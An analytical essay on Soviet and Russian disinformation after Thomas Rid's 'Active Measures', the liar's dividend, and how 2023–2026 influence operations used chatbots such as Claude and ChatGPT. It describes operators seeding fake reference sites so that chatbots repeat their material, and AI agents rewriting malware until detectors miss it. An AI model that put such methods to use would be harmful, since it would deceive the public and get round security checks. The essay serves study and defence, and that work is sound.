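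The third premise has a bigger problem. Rid writes that active measures erode the epistemic order "slowly, subtly, like ice melting", but he also maintains that nobody can measure the effects of disinformation. Surveys can track trust in courts or newspapers over time, but they can't show how much of a decline comes from foreign forgeries and how much from other causes, such as the Vietnam War, which Rid himself says opened deep divisions in American society.

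Rid's best reply would be that a historian can see a process at work without knowing its size. For example, the peace magazines printed their reasons for ignoring the question of forgery, and Schaap printed his for trusting a fake. Rid also quotes the disinformation researcher Kate Starbird, who says that an impact can be meaningful even if it is hard to measure. Some of the damage consists of what people believe about the operation. Rid argues that if a country comes to believe foreign agents decided its election, this belief makes the operation a success, whatever the agents achieved directly.

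This is a fair reply, but it shows only that such damage can happen and that it did happen among some editors and activists, not that disinformation has weakened trust across a whole society. It also makes the theory hard to refute, since a campaign counts as a success if people think it succeeded, and one that nobody noticed may still be weakening trust. The argument is better read as a plausible warning than as a historical finding.

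### When exposure helps the forger

If believing in an operation's success can make it succeed, the people who expose it can also do harm. In *Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat* (2024), Olga Belogolova, Lee Foster, Rid and Gavin Wilde argued that playing down the threat helps the adversary by leaving the public unprepared. Exaggerating it also helps the adversary, they argued, because it spreads the original falsehood and adds a worse one, that foreigners control politicians and that citizens can't think for themselves.

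Rid writes that most Democrats underestimated the interference in the 2016 election before the vote, and most Republicans played it down afterwards. Then, during the special counsel's investigation of 2017 to 2019, many people who followed the subject closely began to overestimate it. Facebook's figure of 126 million users reached by the IRA became a headline, but only about 37% of the views came on or before election day, and a view could mean that someone had scrolled past a post without reading it. According to Rid, the company gave Congress an upper limit because it feared being accused of hiding the problem.

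Belogolova and her co-authors saw the same habit in 2024, when Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, suggested that some people protesting for a ceasefire in Gaza had links to Russia. The four authors thought such claims often lacked evidence and let American leaders avoid responsibility for American arguments. They wanted investigators to ask, before publishing, whether they had evidence they could share and whether exposure would bring new attention to a fading story.

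But silence can also do harm, and the book has examples of both outcomes. When the stolen war plans first surfaced in early 1968, the State Department ordered its embassies neither to confirm nor to deny that they were genuine. The story didn't catch on, and Rid thinks the quick response may have helped. After the 1969 leak had reached several countries, Washington still wouldn't say which pages were real. The KGB and its helpers kept using Johnson's documents, and American officials eventually counted at least twenty appearances. Schaap treated the lack of an early denial as a reason to believe the forged field manual. These cases suggest that officials should ignore a forgery while almost nobody has seen it, but answer in detail once it has spread.

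In his later work Rid also distinguishes two kinds of exposure. Downstream exposure publicises what an operation produced, such as a fake article or a network of accounts. Upstream exposure reveals the people who planned it, along with their budgets, methods and infrastructure. He prefers upstream exposure. Publicising a fake article gives it more readers and gives its makers something to show their clients, as it did at the SDA. Naming the operators and revealing their servers makes it harder for them to continue.

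Herbert Romerstein, who worked on Soviet disinformation at the US Information Agency, suspected that a Czechoslovak press attaché wanted a sample of his letterhead and signature for forgeries. He gave the attaché a letter with distinctive handwritten marks and kept a record of them. Soon after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, newspapers received a letter in which Romerstein supposedly proposed spreading inflated death tolls. The forgery carried his marks, so he could tell where the forgers had got their template.

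Upstream exposure can still backfire when the material is genuine. In the war plans affair, *Der Spiegel* identified the KGB's disinformation department, explained how it had exploited Wendland's death, and named Johnson as the real source. Yet Rid writes that the article enhanced the operation, because it proved that the Americans had lost secret plans. The KGB then sent *Stern*, another German magazine, a list of American nuclear targets. Hack-and-leak operations have the same advantage, since proving that the GRU stole Podesta's emails also helps to prove that Podesta wrote them.

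### Calling real recordings fake

Synthetic media create the opposite problem, because a guilty person can now dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend in 2019. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant saw a real embarrassing statement by one of four politicians, two from each party. Participants read a transcript or text report, except for some in two of the experiments who watched a video.

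In four experiments, the researchers then compared silence with an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. One version said that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. When the story appeared as text, the two versions raised support by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, which are small to medium effects. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. When the story appeared as video, only one of four tests found a gain. In that test, run just after the 2022 elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

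These results give limited support to the fear of a new kind of lie. Calling a story fake worked better than apologising, but not significantly better than a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to use. It had no detectable effect on trust in the media compared with silence, though a single message might be too weak to show one. Schiff and colleagues collected their last data in November 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may now offer less protection against false claims of fakery.

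Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) did find a liar's dividend for video. Participants rated a politician's leadership ability higher when he or she falsely called a video a deepfake than when he or she apologized. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the study compared the false claim with an apology rather than with silence. Some of the difference could come from people rating a politician lower for admitting a mistake.

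In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him and two others was AI-generated, although investigations found that it was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked comments under his statement on X and found that only 1.9% expressed belief in his claim. Some commenters pointed to the recording's inside jokes and overlapping voices, which they thought AI couldn't yet imitate, while others simply distrusted Ardol.

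Mohamed also looked at reactions to a deepfake posted on X, a recording of Sudan's army chief supposedly discussing attacks on civilians. About 82% of the 106 popular comments studied rejected the post and 9% trusted it. Most sceptics objected to the person who posted it or to the politics of the message, and only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. These comments are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion, but they suggest that people can correctly reject a fake for reasons that wouldn't help them spot the next one.

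People can also doubt real evidence without a liar prompting them. During the Iran war in March 2026, some viewers mistook a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for an AI fake, according to the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*. Warnings about deepfakes may increase this doubt. In two online experiments, people who had learned about deepfakes became more likely to disbelieve both genuine and manipulated videos, but no better at telling them apart.

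Recognising a fake doesn't always undo its effect, either. In an experiment with 802 people, *Beyond Credibility* found that a deepfake of a politician hurt the politician's image even though viewers gave it low credibility. Petrova (2026) describes similar findings in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, from a study in which fact-checks didn't repair all the harm. The field manual was a longer-term case, since it kept gaining readers after the embassy had denounced it.

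Wilde argued in *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025) that institutions are the real safeguard against deepfakes. This fits Rid's first premise, since most people have never been able to authenticate a document on their own. A court can ask who made a recording and have experts examine the file, while someone scrolling through a feed usually can't. Even so, *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) warns that a defendant before the International Criminal Court could benefit from calling a genuine video synthetic even if the judges don't believe it. The other side may still have to spend time and money answering the claim.

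The safeguard also depends on how reliable the institution is. In March 2024, members of the Sudanese public made a fake recording of a paramilitary leader plotting with civilian politicians. Although it had already been declared AI-generated, people later shared it as authentic, and Sudan's national television broadcast it.

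## What has AI changed in state disinformation so far?

*Active Measures* came out two and a half years before ChatGPT, and the automation it covers is mostly bots that inflate an operation's numbers. Rid discussed generative AI in October 2024, in an interview with Jurecic and colleagues about the leaked SDA files. He had expected to find some trace of AI in the files and found only one, a memo from June 2023. In it, someone told staff to run memes through ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney in the styles of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky, whereas most of the public worry was about realistic images.

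Rid assumed that staff also used AI for some of their writing, though this is hard to prove from short comments. But the logs contained mistakes and uneven gaps between a comment being posted and someone taking a screenshot of it, so he concluded that people were doing the work by hand.

He also predicted that AI companies would see preparations nobody else could, as long as they hired people who knew what to look for. He inferred this from OpenAI's then-recent report that operators were using its models in the middle stages of their work, to speed up development. Both remarks are now two years old, and we have much more evidence to test them against.

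### More articles and more paperwork

The European Union's diplomatic service found that about a quarter of the influence operations it detected in 2025 used AI. The true share may well be higher, because people looking for machine-written text face the same difficulty Rid had with short comments.

The best before-and-after evidence of AI's effect on the volume of disinformation comes from DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. At first, its operators mostly copied articles from other outlets. In September 2023 they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant, and they accidentally published some of their instructions to it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) found that the site's daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans found the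 later articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

The study compares one site with its own past, so something other than AI, such as a bigger budget, could explain part of the growth. It also doesn't show whether the extra articles attracted more readers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more extreme case among nine influence operations that used Claude. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and the operators sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. More than 250 fake accounts on X promoted the articles, but few real people responded. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

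Russian state media used Claude for more ordinary editorial work. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, which then appeared on a Sputnik Telegram channel and the RIA Novosti news site. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude for headlines, captions and voiceover scripts, some of which went on air. These outlets already had audiences for the extra output.

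Many operators have also used AI for office work. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator behind a pro-Russian radio station had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also had it score staff articles on political criteria and recommend whom to fire. Officials at Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude for doctrine manuals and for planning the Supreme Leader's funeral.

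In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign content. The SDA's staff had put similar effort into impressing the Kremlin. If a chatbot can write such reports in minutes, superiors may receive more of them without learning more about an operation's effects.

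AI has mostly sped up disinformation work that states already did. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) likewise concludes that AI almost certainly improved Iran's influence operations but did not fundamentally change the strategy behind them.

### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. On average, a persuasive conversation moved participants about 9 points relative to a control group. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the shift rose to about 16 points.

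Those methods were mostly extra training for persuasion and instructions to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual made it only slightly more persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive setting, about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A propagandist would have little reason to care, but an opponent who checked the claims would find many false ones to expose.

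These effects are much larger than political persuasion usually produces. The standard deviation of answers on a 100-point scale can't exceed 50 points, so a 9-point shift is at least 0.18 standard deviations. The professional political advertisements in the field experiment that Eady and colleagues cite moved opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but much of the gap probably comes from attention. Hackenburg's participants were paid to take a survey and had agreed to have the conversation. An operator on social media has to find someone who is scrolling past posts and get a reply before any persuasion can start.

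One operation in Anthropic's report did draw people into conversation. Its operators, whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, cloned a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude learn his style from about 8,400 of his posts, then used Claude in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted. Impersonating someone people trust is a way to get their attention, at least until the real person finds out. Anthropic does not report whether anyone's views changed.

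Persuasion may not be the main goal anyway. Jackson and Hendrix write that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. For that purpose, large amounts of cheaply made content and a good invented story may be more useful than skill at arguing. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on the 2024 elections, gives further reasons why AI's effect on elections has been overstated, including the difficulty of reaching the intended audience and the many other things that shape how people vote. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

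### Writing for chatbots

By 2026 the SDA was planning to reach people through chatbots. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, written for Bloomberg, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 newly leaked files dated between May 2023 and April 2026. Under the name "Project 2026", the agency planned a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks, so that search engines and AI chatbots would pick up the material and repeat it to their users.

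Most of the files have no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers believed they were genuine. Bloomberg also used internet records to confirm that 42 websites visible in the leaked screenshots had existed.

There is much less evidence of results. In a document from January 2026, the planners said they had created 200,000 web pages for Germany, but they didn't name the sites, so outsiders can't check the claim. They also set monthly targets of six AI platforms to "train" and 100 edited articles aimed at search engines. For Armenia, the agency proposed a copy of Wikipedia with invented crimes by a leading politician, and hoped for 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, registered in January. Their hosting provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, a frequent target of Russian stories,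 decisively won the election.

Baker and Bengani report no chatbot answer that the project changed. A lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation told them that copies of Wikipedia rarely last because they lack the editors to stay current. That weakness matters less if the copy is meant for programs that collect text to train chatbots. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, thought English-language chatbots might be able to resist such material but worried about smaller languages, for which AI companies have fewer specialists.

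Chatbots can also pick up a falsehood by searching the web when a user asks a question. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the stories about Zelensky's yachts. Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's Gemini, its AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the claim the morning after the video appeared. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

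Brandt blamed a "data void", the period after a false claim appears online but before reliable reporting on it does. Search engines have had this problem for years. Storm-1516 may not have been aiming at chatbots, and nobody has published figures on how many voters asked them about Talarico. Still, the case suggests that, at least for a day, one new, shocking video can affect a chatbot's answers more than a large stock of sham reference pages.

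### How much do the operations run themselves?

In January 2026, researchers predicted in *Science* that one person would soon command "swarms" of thousands of social media accounts. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Russians are coming, the Russians are coming* (2026), the accounts would write unique posts and adapt in real time without constant human oversight. The researchers feared that the swarms could sway elections and eventually end democracy.

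None of Anthropic's nine cases matches this description, although several come close in one respect. An operator in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that used Claude to produce fake Bengali news in batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Another script queued the finished videos on YouTube well in advance. The system needed little supervision, but it ran on a fixed schedule and did not adapt to its audience. It promoted the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. A one-person operation is also too small to count as an active measure in Rid's sense.

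An Istanbul technology company built a platform for Malaysia with about a thousand fake accounts on X. Each account went through a "warm-up" period to make it look real before it joined a campaign. The network was close to a swarm in size, but much of the work was inflating numbers, including a request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The People's Mojahedin operation had an AI agent with long-term memory files, which let it keep producing content without someone directing every session, though a committee still approved the work.

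Anthropic tied only one of these persona networks to a state. It linked an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, with about 300 fake influencer accounts, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator used a permanent instruction file to keep Claude on the same mission across hundreds of sessions. The operator also wrote testimony about the war in Sudan, with no mention of the Emirates, for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in its overview that ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session, but in the case study it says it can't confirm that any of it reached its audience.

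AI has worked more autonomously in hacking. Anthropic also caught a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they didn't. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. Anthropic doesn't say that any of the mail became public, but hack-and-leak operations start with this kind of theft, as the leak of Podesta's emails did. Rid told Jurecic in 2024 that leaks are probably what professionals worry about most, because a democratic press has to cover authentic, newsworthy documents even when it knows a foreign service stole them. AI may therefore contribute more to active measures by helping to steal documents than by writing posts.

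### What can the AI companies see?

Rid's prediction about visibility has held up well. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company's investigators traced AI-generated social media posts to the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Of 36 articles the investigators checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. None of the site's articles came from OpenAI's models. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts, but those posts exposed the rest of the operation.

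OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers on real research-hosting sites. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (September 2026), Brandt argued that AI companies should publish threat reports as regularly as social media companies do, because AI companies see activity that platforms and governments may miss.

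The Dark Clark reports gave OpenAI a view of an operation's internal communications that Cold War investigators usually got only from defectors. They also provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). The operation ran a fake Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Stasi had fooled Leo Wagner in much the same way in 1972. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

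Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (content confined to a single community on one platform) to Six. The table gives their ratings for the operations above and for a Kenyan operation whose operator produced tweets in batches of 50 to praise a government minister.

| Operation | State link reported by the company | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets | None found | One |
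| LKM's news sites | None found | Two |
| Malaysian platform | None reported | Two |
| People's Mojahedin network | None (exiled opposition) | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | None found | Three |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Iran | Three |
| Network against the Muslim Brotherhood | United Arab Emirates | Three |
| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia | Three (lower end) |
| Central African radio | Russia | Four |
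| Dark Clark | Operators in Russia | Five |

The two highest ratings went to operations that relied heavily on people and institutions outside the chatbot. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, set up the FM radio station in 2017. Dark Clark employed local researchers, and its operators told a superior that they had got false stories into the news. That claim deserves some caution, because the SDA exaggerated in the same kind of report. The ratings also measure how far content travelled, not how it affected anyone's opinions.

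AI companies have large blind spots too. Anthropic says it can often see an operation while its makers are still building it, but loses sight of it once it goes live. It found the Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI, and the Central African one through a tip from researchers who track Wagner. Operators also spread their work across several companies. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how a Russian group that the company had already exposed came back and tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools.

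An operator who runs a downloaded model on a private server leaves no logs with any AI company. The research group gnidaproject, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, cites a US Treasury statement that a GRU unit gave money and guidance for an "AI server" and a network of 100 websites. The group thinks the work almost certainly involved John Mark Dougan, an American who ran fake news sites for Storm-1516. Threat reports are therefore a record of operators who used commercial chatbots and got caught. Although the reports are very good evidence of how those operators worked, they reveal little about how common AI is among more careful ones.

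### The 2026 midterms

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a network, probably from China, that campaigned against new data centres in the United States. In October, people familiar with US intelligence told Bloomberg that Russia was the most aggressive foreign actor online around the midterms, with China and Iran also active. But Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, added that it was unclear whether these countries were using AI-planned propaganda campaigns against the vote itself.

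Americans themselves produced much of the deceptive AI content. It falls outside Rid's definition of active measures because its makers were competing for votes at home rather than trying to weaken a foreign adversary.
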